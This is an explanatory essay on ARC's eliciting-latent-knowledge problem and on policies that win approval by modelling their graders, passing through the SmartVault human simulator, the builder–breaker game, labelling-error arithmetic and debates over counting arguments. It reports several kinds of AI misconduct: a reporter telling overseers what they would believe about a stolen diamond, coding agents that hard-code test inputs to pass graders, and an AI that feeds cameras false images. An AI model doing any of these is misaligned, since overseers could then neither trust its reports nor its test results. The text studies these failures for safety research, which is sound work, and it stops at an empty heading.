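# Worst-case and likely-case reasoning about policies that fit all feedback by modelling the feedback process

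## Two policies that receive the same feedback

In machine learning, a policy is the rule a model uses to turn inputs into outputs or actions. Engineers give the model feedback rather than writing this rule themselves. They show it correct answers or score what it produces, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its behaviour fits the feedback. Feedback covers only finitely many situations, so more than one policy can fit it equally well.

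Two policies often receive the same feedback because an accidental feature goes along with the intended one in training, which is a familiar engineering problem. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right through each level when its designers wanted it to collect a coin, and a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. Both did well in training. A less familiar problem arises when a policy tracks the feedback itself. The intended policy earns approval by doing the task or telling the truth, while a feedback-modelling policy predicts what the evaluators will approve and produces that. As long as the evaluators approve only good work, the two policies' results look the same, and AI safety researchers disagree about how much this should worry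 anyone who uses such a training method.

### Learning from labels and learning from rewards

In supervised learning, people supply a set of inputs together with the correct outputs, which are called labels. The model produces its own output for each input, and a formula called the loss turns the mismatch between output and label into a number. An algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, nudges the model's internal numbers in the direction that lowers the loss, then does so again, a great many times. For inputs x₁ to xₙ with labels y₁ to yₙ, the total loss of a policy f is

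L(f) = ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)

where ℓ measures the mismatch on a single example. The policy enters this sum only through its outputs on the n training inputs. If two policies give the same outputs there, they have the same loss, however differently they arrive at those outputs and whatever they would do with an input outside the set. Something other than the data then has to settle which one training finds. The general name for that something is inductive bias; a tendency to find simple rules before complicated ones would be an example.

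Reinforcement learning doesn't need to be given correct answers. The model makes an attempt, a grader gives it a score called the reward, and the algorithm uses that score to make similar attempts more or less likely in future. The grader may be a person, a program that runs tests on code, or a reward model, which is a second network trained to imitate human ratings. The grader is part of a larger feedback process, which includes the people who write the labels and tests and the machinery that records their verdicts. If the grader scores only outputs, two policies that act alike on every training task earn the same reward, just as they would have the same loss.

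### The SmartVault

The standard example of the problem comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit. It describes a building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond and many sensors and actuators for keeping thieves away from it. The actuators are too complicated for people to operate well, so an AI system operates them. Its core is a predictor, a model that takes what the camera shows now and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show afterwards. People watch these forecasts and judge whether the outcome looks good. The system learns to predict those judgments, searches through many action sequences, and carries out one whose forecast looks good.

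A forecast can look good for bad reasons. In Scott Alexander's retelling for general readers, *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens, so the film shows a diamond on its pedestal and the viewer is satisfied. No part of the search has to be malicious for it to select a plan with this result. It ranks plans by how their films look, and a plan that tampers with the camera can produce an excellent film.

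However, the predictor must somehow have taken the photograph into account, since it could hardly forecast the film correctly if nothing in its internal computation reflected what was going to happen in front of the lens. Christiano and colleagues use the term "latent knowledge" for information that the predictor uses for its predictions but that the film does not reveal. To elicit it, they propose adding another component, the reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in plain language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

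People can write reliable labels only for situations they understand, so the simplest plan is to train the reporter on those. A weak AI runs the vault for a while, acting in ways people can follow from the film and the list of actions. Now and then it tampers with a sensor, but so crudely that everyone notices. People label these episodes, and the reporter learns to match the labels. The engineers hope that the reporter will go on answering honestly when a much stronger AI takes over and people can no longer follow its actions. In an earlier forum post, *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano called this the naive training strategy and reported that a large share of the optimists he had talked to in machine learning expected some version of it to work.

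### The direct translator and the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. To make them concrete, they assume that the predictor and the human both use Bayes nets to model the world. A Bayes net is a set of variables linked by arrows that show which depends on which, with probabilities attached. The human's net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in the robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might have no such variable, and instead have one for every point in space that records what is there.

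The direct translator is the intended policy. It goes through the predictor's points, finds where the diamond is, sets the human variable accordingly and reads off the answer. The human simulator is the feedback-modelling policy. It takes from the predictor only the film and the actions, works out what a person who saw that film and those actions would conclude, and gives that as its answer. With s for the predictor's internal state, v for the film, a for the actions and q for the question, the two rules are:

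- direct translator: answer(q, translate(s))
- human simulator: answer(q, infer(v, a))

Both policies end with the same step, which derives an answer from a picture of the world in human terms, but they get that picture from different sources.

On an ordinary day, a robber tries the door, the vault locks it, and the diamond stays in place. The predictor's state represents the diamond as being on the pedestal, so the direct translator answers yes. A person watching the film would believe the diamond was there, so the human simulator also answers yes.

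Now suppose the robber has taken the diamond but tampered with the camera clumsily, hanging a photograph crookedly over the lens so that its white border shows. In the predictor's state the pedestal is empty, so the direct translator answers no. The human simulator also answers no, because a person watching the film would notice the border and conclude that the diamond was gone. Since the human simulator reproduces the viewer's judgment, including any suspicion of tampering, training it on obvious fraud doesn't correct it.

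Finally, suppose the stronger AI swaps the diamond for a fake, using steps whose purpose no human could follow and leaving a result no human could detect on film. The predictor's state still represents the real diamond as being somewhere else, so the direct translator answers no. The human simulator answers yes, because a careful person would see a diamond and nothing wrong.

| Is the diamond still on the pedestal? | Truth | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it reliably? |
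|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy tampering | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hidden tampering | No | No | **Yes** | No |

The reporters give different answers only on the row that the training data cannot contain. Their outputs are the same on every other row, so their loss is the same, and Christiano and colleagues conclude that it is not obvious which of them gradient descent would find. If it finds the human simulator, asking the reporter questions gives no protection, because the reporter will also fail to expose a plan that fools the viewer.

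Some absurd rules fit any finite data set. For example, a reporter might answer correctly in every year except 2022 and say "banana" then. Christiano and colleagues set such rules aside on the ground that realistic regularization (techniques that steer training away from needlessly contrived fits) would deal with them. The human simulator is harder to dismiss, because "say what the labeller would say" compactly describes how the labels came about. In that respect it accounts for the data better than "say what is true".

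The other objection, that more data would help, holds for some policies but not for the human simulator, which says what the questioner believes. In Alexander's example of a case where data does help, trainers want a language model to stop repeating superstitions. They reward it for replying that nothing happens when you break a mirror and that only the superstitious think otherwise. The model might learn to give this reply to every question, including what happens when you stick a fork in an electrical socket. One training example about the socket rules out that policy. But no further example rules out the human simulator if the questioner writes the labels, because each new label matches what the questioner believes. If the labeller gets an answer wrong, the human simulator copies the error and ends up with a lower loss than the honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling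 errors aside. They think there are plausible ways to get the error rate in a training set down to zero, and that learning the honest reporter is hard enough without errors.

Christiano and colleagues also keep the question simple. Whether the diamond is in the room has a plain answer, even when nobody can find it out. They exclude puzzles about what counts as the same diamond, such as whether it would still be the same stone if someone replaced its carbon atoms one at a time over many years. In the discussion under *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the work, Cotra added that the means of the theft may be beyond human understanding as long as the outcome is not. So the human simulator's "yes" is unambiguously false, even though the system has the information to answer correctly. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayes nets are a simplification and expect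 a real predictor to be far messier. They use the vault as a test case in a game of proposals and counterexamples, where a case can be atypical as long as it is plausible.

### The same pair in a coding model

A more everyday example comes from reinforcement learning. Suppose a company trains a model to write programs, and the grader runs each program on some test inputs and gives reward if the outputs are right. If the task is to sort a list of numbers and the tests use five lists, a program that sorts will pass, but so will one that compares its input with the five lists and returns the stored answer for the one that matches.

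This also happens on larger tasks. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 substantial programming tasks, each with a written specification and visible tests. The visible tests check features one at a time, while hidden tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and the hidden tests require both in a single query. One agent, asked to write a compiler, submitted 2,900 lines built around a lookup table of memorized test inputs. *SpecBench* measures how far an agent has gamed its tests by subtracting its hidden pass rate from its visible pass rate. Gaming may not explain the whole gap, since an honest but mediocre programmer would leave one too. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that also uses hidden tests, treats failing them as only a potential sign of cheating.

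The lookup table is a single output, and the policy is the rule that produced it. The rule comparable to the human simulator would be to work out what the tests will check and write whatever passes. If the tests are thorough, a model with this policy writes a program that works, because nothing else will pass. It also avoids any shortcut that it expects the tests to catch. A model that simply tries to write working code would behave differently only where the tests have a gap, and those cases are the coding equivalent of hidden tampering.

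A lookup table doesn't always come from a policy that models the feedback process. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) catalogues bad behaviour by coding agents, with separate entries for code that branches on visible test inputs or file names and for agents that reason about hidden tests or the grader when they choose their final patch. An agent could write code that branches on test inputs out of habit, without any model of a grader, whereas it would need one to reason about hidden tests.

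The coding case is also easier to correct than the vault case. A suspicious programmer can write another test, because people still know what a sorted list is. When the theft is hidden, no human knows the right answer to write down.

### Predicting an evaluator and valuing reward

A feedback-modelling policy need not want approval. The human simulator, as defined, only uses a model of a human to compute its answers. If it were offered a way to alter the file that stores its scores, the rule "answer as the viewer would" would give it no reason to accept, though a policy that valued reward for its own sake would have one.

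The literature does not always distinguish these. Christiano's earlier post begins with a policy that predicts how a human would answer, then extends the idea to any policy that games the loss function, and he says he often has in mind models that are intrinsically motivated to do so. The later report does not require such a motive. Højmark and colleagues, working at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. Their definition deliberately covers both models that treat approval as an end in itself and models that seek it for some other goal, such as avoiding modification. It excludes policies that earn high reward with no notion of a grader, such as the boat in a racing game that learned to circle and hit targets for points without finishing the race, though they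 admit that the boundary is not sharp.

In one test, a user asks a model for an odd number, and data attached to the request describes a grader that rewards even ones. A model that answers "4" has put the grader's apparent preference ahead of the user's request. That answer alone does not show whether the model cares about reward as such or has only learned to give graders what they look for.

The distinction affects what later evidence can prove. Alex Turner has argued that learned policies do not generally aim at reward. Even if he is right, a reporter could still be a human simulator, because a human simulator does not aim at reward. Conversely, a model's lengthy reasoning about its grader does not prove that it values reward above everything else.

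One side holds that if a policy that models the feedback process would score as well in training as the intended policy, the training method is inadequate until someone can explain why training would not find the feedback-modelling policy. The other side replies that some bad policies will fit any finite body of feedback, so a method should be judged by how likely training is to find one. They would estimate that likelihood from how training works and how often such policies have turned up.

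## The argument from existence: what follows if such a policy is possible

The case against a training method that could yield a feedback-modelling policy has four premises:

1. A feedback-modelling policy fits all the training feedback at least as well as the intended policy.
2. Nothing in the training method favours the intended policy.
3. The two policies behave differently in situations that matter.
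4. People should not rely on a method that may yield a policy that behaves badly in those situations.

If all four are true, people should not rely on the method. Christiano and colleagues give a short version of this argument just after they introduce the two SmartVault reporters. They write that if the labellers never make a mistake, the reporters "have identical loss", so the human simulator might be the one that training finds. They call that possibility "enough to make us worried" and ask for either an argument that the strategy won't fail or a new strategy. Anyone who wants to use the method therefore has to explain why training won't produce the human simulator, even if nobody has shown that it will.

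### Five claims about a bad policy

Someone who says that a method "could" produce a bad policy may mean only that people can describe such a policy. They may also mean that it fits the training data, that gradient descent can reach it, or that training is likely to find it. Whether the policy would then do harm is a separate question. People often conflate these claims, but each can be true when the next is false.

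A reporter that answers "yes" to every question is easy to describe, but it doesn't fit the data, because the right label for clumsy tampering is "no". Christiano and colleagues also consider a reporter that draws every inference that follows from what a human knows. It would fit the labels, but the computation is intractable, so no training run could produce it. They replace it with a reporter that draws the best inferences it can.

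A policy can also fit the data and be within reach of gradient descent without being a likely result of training. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope give an example in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), an essay against the view that future AI systems will probably scheme, that is, feign good behaviour while pursuing hidden goals. In the example, Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained classifiers with an extra loss term that rewarded them for doing badly on a held-out set of examples. These "poisoned" classifiers were almost perfect on the training set but no better than chance on new cases. Many of them lay close to the networks that ordinary training finds. Yet training without the extra term produced a network that was perfect on the training set and 98.5% accurate on new cases.

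Finally, a likely policy may be harmless. If people could always follow what the SmartVault was doing, a human simulator would give them correct answers.

| Claim | Poisoned classifier | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can describe it | Yes | Yes |
| It fits the training data | Yes, almost perfectly | Yes, if the labels match what the labellers believe |
| Gradient descent can reach it | Yes, with an altered loss | Plausible, but the four premises don't establish it |
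| Ordinary training is likely to find it | No | The four premises leave this open |
| It does harm | Yes, it only guesses on new cases | Yes, if the system does things that people can't see |

### Does the argument prove too much?

The main objection to the first premise is that it is too easy to satisfy. Infinitely many bad policies fit any finite set of data. If the existence of one such policy were enough to reject a method, nobody could rely on machine learning for anything, even for arithmetic.

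Belrose and Pope work through the arithmetic case, using an experiment in which Caballero and colleagues trained networks to add pairs of numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible sums, and the training set contained 992 problems. Any function that gets those 992 right fits the data perfectly, whatever it does with the other 99,999,008. The number of such functions has more than 430 million digits. The fraction of them that get even half of the remaining sums right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute, yet the networks learned to add.

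Belrose and Pope use this example against a different argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives its general form, in which a space contains many more Xs than Ys, so without a strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. That inference gives the wrong answer in the addition case. The argument from existence doesn't count anything, so the example doesn't refute it. But an adder that gets the 992 training problems right and fails on the rest also exists, and engineers sensibly ignore it, so defenders of the argument from existence need to explain why the human simulator deserves more attention.

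One explanation is that the human simulator is natural to learn. In *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano calls both honest answering and predicting human answers "natural", and thinks predicting human answers is especially natural for a model whose main task already requires it to predict people. The rule for a bad adder, by contrast, needs an arbitrary clause for where to go wrong. This seems right, but a rule that is short in English may not be short, or easy to find, for a neural network. Carlsmith, whose report on scheming Belrose and Pope are answering, complains that discussions of simplicity in that debate are often vague about what simplicity means and how training is supposed to select for it.

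A second explanation is that testing on new cases can catch a bad adder or a poisoned classifier, but it doesn't expose a human simulator if the same people label the new cases. That weakens Belrose and Pope's evidence against the worry. They write that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalize the way humans want, and they cite work by John Miller and colleagues, who found that performance in training predicts performance on test sets that look fairly different. These results are good evidence that networks learn broad patterns rather than nonsense. However, "say what is true" and "say what the labeller would believe" are both broad patterns, and a test can't distinguish them unless someone knows a right answer that the labeller would get wrong.

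The last explanation is that real labels contain mistakes, and some mistakes favour the human simulator outright.

### How much labelling errors matter

If the labellers mistake a glass copy for the diamond, the human simulator matches their label and the direct translator doesn't, so the simulator fits the feedback better.

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure the advantage. For two policies that might explain the same labels,

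posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how much more probable one policy is than the other before seeing the labels. Here they represent the inductive bias of training. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the labels are under one policy than under the other. If we take logarithms to base 2, we add these quantities instead of multiplying them, and the unit is the bit. An advantage of one bit doubles the odds. Under a common convention, each extra bit needed to write a policy down halves its prior probability, so a policy that is 100 bits shorter starts with an advantage of 100 bits.

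Now take 10,000 yes/no labels of which 50, or 0.5%, are wrong, and suppose that a simulator of the labeller predicts every label with certainty, including the wrong ones. The probability it gives to the whole set is 1, which costs it nothing. An honest reporter knows the true answers but not where the labeller slipped. The best it can do is to allow for the error rate and give each label a 99.5% chance of matching the truth. The probability it gives to the whole set is

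0.995⁹⁹⁵⁰ × 0.005⁵⁰

The honest reporter loses about 0.0072 bits on each of the 9,950 correct labels, or 72 bits in all, and 7.64 bits on each of the 50 wrong ones, or 382 bits. The total is about 454 bits, so the labels favour the simulator by a factor of 2⁴⁵⁴, a number with 137 digits. To be favoured overall, the honest reporter would have to be more than 454 bits simpler than the simulator.

This depends on whether the errors were predictable. If the labeller sometimes hits the wrong key at random, the simulator can't predict those errors either, so it has to allow for them just as the honest reporter does.

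| Errors among 10,000 labels | Cost to honest reporter (bits) | Cost to simulator (bits) | Simulator's advantage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, all predictable | 454 | 0 | 454 |
| 50, half of them predictable | 454 | 252 | 202 |
| 50, none predictable | 454 | 454 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If there are no errors, or nobody can predict them, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the comparison depends only on the prior. If the errors are predictable, more data of the same quality makes the honest reporter's position worse. At 100,000 labels the simulator's advantage is about 4,540 bits, while any advantage the honest reporter has from being simpler stays the same size. An honest reporter that was 100 bits simpler would still be ahead after eight predictable errors in 10,000 labels, which give the simulator about 94 bits, but not after nine, which give it about 104.

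In an appendix on data errors, Christiano and colleagues call this tolerance a margin of error. They say that learning the honest reporter in some sense requires data with no systematic error, because the human simulator can copy any such error. But a training method that favoured the honest reporter on perfect data would still do so with some small amount of error. They therefore want to find such a method first and then see how large the margin is. If the method needed only 10,000 data points, it could clearly tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. If it needed a billion, the rate would have to be about one in a billion, which they think may be achievable with enough care and paranoia.

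Christiano and colleagues also suggest ways to reduce the damage. One is to stop asking the reporter to imitate people, and instead compare its answer with an alternative and penalize it only if it is unambiguously worse. As a commenter under *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* pointed out, a correct answer can have many wordings, and picking the one a particular person would use takes a good understanding of how that person thinks. Such arbitrary choices help a simulator in the same way as predictable errors. The comparison is hard to apply to forecasts. If the reporter gave the diamond a 10% chance of staying in the room and it stays, that single outcome doesn't prove that 90% would have been a better answer, although Christiano and colleagues think a better model of the possible outcomes would solve this.

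They would also train an AI critic to point out how a labeller might be mistaken, and let people leave a case unlabelled when they are no longer sure. They would look for the few data points that most affect the reporter's answers where the two policies disagree, then recheck or discard them. A reporter that learned from less data would also leave less room for error, but they warn that if it learned faster by sharing parts of the predictor, it might also acquire the predictor's model of humans and more easily become a human simulator.

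Not everyone thinks data errors are the lesser problem. Christiano and colleagues cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who seems tentatively hopeful about contemporary systems but expects trouble with sufficiently powerful ones, because the best possible predictor of the recorded labels will always take account of the person who recorded them. The calculation above supports his argument for the best possible predictor, but much less for the network a training run actually produces.

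### Why gradient descent may not follow the calculation

The Bayesian calculation compares two finished policies, whereas gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a single policy in small steps. The 50 errors are half a percent of the examples, and the gain of 454 bits over 10,000 labels is less than a twentieth of a bit per label. If training stops early, it may never capture so small a gain.

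The network could also fit the errors without simulating anyone, by learning to answer honestly and memorizing the 50 wrong labels as exceptions. In the Bayesian accounts this gains almost nothing, because it takes about 450 bits to specify which 50 of 10,000 answers to reverse. But gradient descent doesn't penalize memorization according to how many bits it takes, and a network with billions of adjustable numbers can easily store 50 exceptions. Once it has memorized them, the honest policy fits the training labels as well as the simulator does, so the errors no longer give the simulator an advantage.

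The departure from Bayes can hurt as well as help. If a network reaches the human simulator first and its loss is already zero, the gradient is zero too, so the loss doesn't push the network towards the honest reporter, even if the honest reporter is simpler. The 454 bits therefore measure how strongly the labels should sway an ideal reasoner choosing between only these two policies, not which policy a given training run will find.

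### What "nothing favours the intended policy" means

When the labels are clean, the second premise has to carry most of the argument. It is true that nothing in the data favours the intended policy, since the two losses are identical. But a training method also includes the design of the network, its starting point and the algorithm that adjusts it, and these are bound to favour some policies over others. Engineers can add a preference of their own, called a regularizer, by minimizing

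L(f) + λR(f)

where L is the loss from the labels, R is a penalty for something like complexity or computing time, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. If two reporters have the same L, as Christiano and colleagues assume when they discuss such penalties, training will favour whichever has the lower R. Ordinary training has preferences too, even when nobody has written them down. Taken literally, then, the second premise could easily be false. The undeclared preference might be for the direct translator, or it might be for the human simulator.

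In *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, Alexander writes that with an error-free list of answers the AI will have no reason to prefer truth to the questioner's opinion, and that it will decide "for inscrutable AI reasons, or just flip a coin". Unlike a coin flip, an inscrutable bias could produce the honest reporter every time, or never. Not knowing which way the bias points is no reason to put the odds of getting that reporter at 50%.

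Belrose and Pope argue against this kind of reasoning, which they call the principle of indifference. It gives equal probability to every outcome when we have no reason to favour one, but the probabilities then depend on how we divide up the outcomes. Anything has a 50% chance if the only options are that it happens or it doesn't. If we count one honest reporter and one human simulator, each gets a half. If we instead count a separate simulator for each of nine labellers, the honest reporter's probability falls to a tenth, though the training hasn't changed.

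The second premise is easier to defend as the claim that nobody has given a good reason to think this method favours the intended policy. That claim justifies asking for such a reason, but it doesn't establish how likely the method is to produce the intended policy.

### Where the two policies come apart

The third premise is the most secure of the four, at least for the SmartVault. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two possible worlds that would look exactly the same to a person, although the diamond is on the pedestal in one and gone in the other. The human simulator gives the same answer in both, so it must be wrong in one of them, while the direct translator tells them apart. This difference suggests a regularizer that would reward reporters whose answers vary more. If it worked, the method would favour the intended policy and the second premise would fail.

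Such a pair of worlds can exist whether the bad one comes up often or rarely. Suppose one in a million of the films that seem to show a safe diamond conceals a theft. A human simulator that answered questions about a random sample of these films would be wrong one time in a million, and many people would happily use it. But the SmartVault picks plans because their films look good, and the stronger its search, the more likely it is to find a plan that tampers with the camera. So the third premise depends partly on what people connect the model to, which the training method alone doesn't determine.

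### What "may" means

Whether the fourth premise is plausible depends on what "may" means. If a method "may" yield a bad policy whenever nobody has ruled that out, the premise sets a very strict standard, and someone who relies on ordinary engineering judgment can reasonably reject it. If "may" means that there is an appreciable chance, hardly anyone would object to the premise, provided the harm was serious. But then the first three premises don't show that the method "may" yield the human simulator, because they don't establish how likely that is. The argument fails if it uses the first sense to show that the method is dangerous and the second to condemn it.

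Christiano avoids this slide by openly adopting the strict standard. His essay *My research methodology* describes a scenario much like the SmartVault's, in which an AI trained on human evaluations covertly gathers resources and uses them to feed the cameras convincing false images. He thinks something like this is pretty likely eventually, but far from certain, and that it might take a long time. He doesn't need a firmer estimate, because he sees no contradiction between the scenario and what he knows about the world. On that basis he judges that training on human feedback would fail in the worst case he finds plausible, and he goes on searching for a method that wouldn't.

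Christiano says that most techniques for avoiding the worst kinds of misalignment depend on detailed facts about what neural networks learn and how they generalize. He would like to find one that works however those facts turn out. That is a sensible way to choose what to work on, but a company deciding whether to use human feedback this year would also want to know how likely the failure is with its own models, how much damage it would do, whether other safeguards would catch it, and what it would use instead.

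## The worst-case test: ARC's game of proposals and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues put the strict standard into practice by playing a game with two roles. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes how it might fail. They play on paper, without training a model. One round has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy, such as "label only the episodes that people understand".
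2. The breaker describes a test case: how the predictor works internally and how the human labellers think.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy ought to produce in that test case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
5. The builder can object that the scenario is implausible, either because its details contradict one another or because training would find the good reporter after all.

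The breaker needs another test case if the objection succeeds, and the builder needs another strategy if it fails. The naive strategy for the SmartVault failed in this way when the breaker described the human simulator.

Both players can start with vague ideas. A builder might propose only "use AI assistants to help the labellers", and if the breaker can defeat every version of that idea at once, nobody has to work out the details. If the breaker can't, the builder adds details until the proposal is specific enough to attack. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a mathematician who leaves a proof informal, believing they could make it formal if necessary.

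The game can end with the builder finding a strategy that nobody can break despite trying hard, which researchers would then try on real models. It can also end with the breaker finding a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of. In *My research methodology*, Christiano counts a general account of why alignment might be impossible as a second kind of victory, because it would show what makes alignment difficult and what a working method would have to assume about the world.

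### What the breaker has to show

To win, the breaker has to argue that the model gave a bad answer despite having the knowledge to give a better one. A wrong answer alone isn't enough, since every model lacks some knowledge. Christiano and colleagues break down what the breaker must argue into three requirements.

The model has to understand the question, and it does if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean. For example, a model that can predict what people say about diamonds and about things being "still in the room" should understand the question "Is the diamond still in the room?"

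The answer also has to be unambiguously wrong. This usually means that the question is about something concrete and easy to understand, and that the case is a central example of it. For instance, "yes" is plainly false if someone took the diamond and left a fake.

Finally, the model has to know that its answer is wrong. The clearest sign is that it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event happened. For instance, it predicts that the camera will show a diamond because a convincing fake will be on the pedestal, but it answers that the real diamond is there. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge. They say they don't need one yet, because every proposal so far has failed in cases where the model clearly knew. They would consider it significant progress if the only failures left were debatable ones.

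These requirements make the breaker's task fairly hard, because they exclude philosophical puzzles, honest mistakes, and questions the model could have misread.

### What "plausible" means

The breaker's counterexample doesn't have to be likely. Christiano and colleagues argue that a predictor that uses a Bayes net is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible, so the strategy must still work if the predictor uses one, "regardless of how likely that is". The builder can dismiss a counterexample only by showing that it contradicts itself or something we know about the world.

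In the comments under *My research methodology*, Rohin Shah asked how Christiano decides that a failure story is compelling enough for him to go back to searching for a new algorithm. Christiano answered that a story is "basically plausible until proven implausible", and that this gave him a pretty low bar.

Some stories still don't meet this standard. One of Christiano's stories concerned a method that searches for a world model that people can use to predict videos. In it, the AI learns a model that simulates atoms and reads the video data directly off them. People who used this model would predict the videos well without knowing which atoms made up a diamond or a thief. Adding an explanation of that would make the model more complicated without improving its predictions, so the search would not favor a model that included one.

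Christiano then noticed that the story was inconsistent. The computer running the simulation is part of the world it has to simulate, and a detailed low-level simulation can't include the computer it runs on. He briefly withdrew the story, then revised it. The AI would have to model some parts of the world only roughly, at a high level, but its model could still work at a lower level than people are used to, or be simple and alien. Either would bring back the original difficulty. He concluded that the revised story could probably happen and that the method needed improving or replacing.

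If a story conflicts with a belief about the world, Christiano may add that belief to a list of explicit assumptions and throw out every story that violates it. The list is useful even to someone who rejects his standard, because it shows what a safety argument depends on.

Many people tell Christiano that his task is impossible because any algorithm must go badly wrong under some conditions. The story "the model meets something unexpected and does something terrible" does seem to apply to every algorithm, but it doesn't end every round because players can demand more detail. For the hacked cameras, Christiano suggests specifying which configuration files the AI changes, how an outside attacker gets in, and why the result earns a higher score. Nobody can specify a whole world, so the players have to judge when a story is detailed enough. Christiano admits that "plausible" is vague and that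 traditional computer scientists have a better-grounded idea of a hard case, because they can write down the exact input on which an algorithm fails.

Another commenter proposed a scale of five standards, which helps to locate his:

| Standard | When a researcher is satisfied with a method |
|---|---|
| Naive | There is a story about how it works |
| Typical-case | After a hard search for ways it could fail, failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome |
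| Worst-case | After a hard search, nobody can think of a plausible failure |
| Ordinary paranoia | After a hard search, nobody can think of a logically and physically possible failure |
| Security mindset | There is also a written argument that it won't fail, from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true |

The commenter placed Christiano at "worst-case" and asked whether that differed from "ordinary paranoia". Christiano replied that he didn't think the two were very different. He expected the best remaining failure story to become less and less plausible until it was obviously implausible. He saw the last row as a later stopping point for the same kind of work, and expected experiments to increasingly replace theory as the work moved towards it.

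### Trying to fix the problem with better data

The naive strategy can't rule out the human simulator because the strategy's training labels record what an observer would conclude. An obvious remedy is to get labels from someone who knows more than the observer.

Christiano and colleagues first let a trusted person operate the vault by hand and try to fool other people who are watching. The operator, who knows the plan, writes the labels. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer happens to check 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and believes the film. A reporter that simulates this observer now answers "yes" where the label is "no", so training penalizes it.

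The breaker replies with a better simulator. It searches the same human picture of the world as thoroughly as it can, like an observer patient enough to check all one hundred weaknesses, so it catches the operator's trick. It still makes a mistake if the predictor fails to detect the tampering, but so does the honest reporter, the direct translator, because it can only translate what the predictor represents. The honest reporter therefore no longer does better than the simulator on any training example. The two give different answers later, when the stronger AI corrupts the computer's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knows.

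The builder could respond by teaching people about transistors. AI assistants could run experiments, check arguments and explain what they found, and the operator could then use this knowledge to stage harder deceptions. Proposals for training such assistants safely include debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and iterated amplification, which splits hard questions into parts small enough for people to check. Christiano and colleagues doubt that these proposals are complete, but assume for the sake of argument that the assistants work and report honestly.

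Even then, the breaker can object that the assistants may need far more computation than the predictor. The predictor got its knowledge from gradient descent, which keeps whatever improves the predictions, whether or not anyone could explain it. The assistants have to produce knowledge that people can follow. Christiano and colleagues compare training a stronger version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with training a model that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. They find it very plausible that the second would take much more computation.

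This counts as a failure because ARC wants a competitive solution, one that needs only slightly more computation than building the same system without an honest reporter. Otherwise, ARC fears, someone would build the system without one. On a limited budget, people end up understanding less than the predictor does. The bad reporter then simulates the best-informed humans that the budget can produce, and it fails if the AI tampers with the camera in a way that even those humans wouldn't understand.

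The builder's last proposal, imitative generalization, tries to give people the benefits of gradient descent directly. A computer searches through possible changes to people's picture of the world and keeps the ones that would let them predict the videos best. This is the method in Christiano's story about atoms. If it works as hoped, the operator understands as much as the predictor and can write correct labels even for the transistor trick.

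The counterexample is that the best model of the world for predicting videos may not include the concept of a diamond. Christiano and colleagues hope the search would add a theory of transistors and keep "diamond" and "robber" unchanged, but in the worst case it discards the familiar concepts altogether. People could then predict videos very well but would not know how to use the model to find out what had happened to the diamond.

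### Ontology identification

An ontology here is the set of things a model of the world treats as existing. The game leads to an ontology mismatch, in which the AI's model and the human's model describe the same world in different terms. Ontology identification is the problem of finding the correct correspondence between the two models when the AI's knowledge takes the simple form of a probabilistic model such as a Bayes net.

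A mismatch is easiest to picture in physics, where people think about solid objects and the AI models atoms. An AI might also predict how a society will behave from principles about how ideas spread, without representing any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about mismatches that are messy. They point out that researchers who look inside large language models find some computations they recognize and many they don't.

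ARC leaves open the possibility that people could find the right correspondence. Suppose aliens were simulating our universe and gave us their code, along with the program that turns it into a video of our lives. Discovering the rules in that code ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the code in hand we might work out in a few years which parts of it correspond to tables and people, and the answer might be obvious once we saw it. However, being able to recognize the right correspondence doesn't yet give us a way to train a model to use it. If engineers just search for a mapping that fits the labels, they may get the human simulator again.

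Ontology identification is only part of ELK. A real predictor might also contain learned parts that pursue their own goals, which Christiano and colleagues treat as a separate kind of counterexample. They were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or only 5% of the remaining difficulty.

### Penalizing the human simulator

The builder can also add a regularizer that penalizes a reporter for how it works. Christiano and colleagues again assume error-free labels, so training favors whichever of the two reporters has the lower penalty.

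#### Complexity

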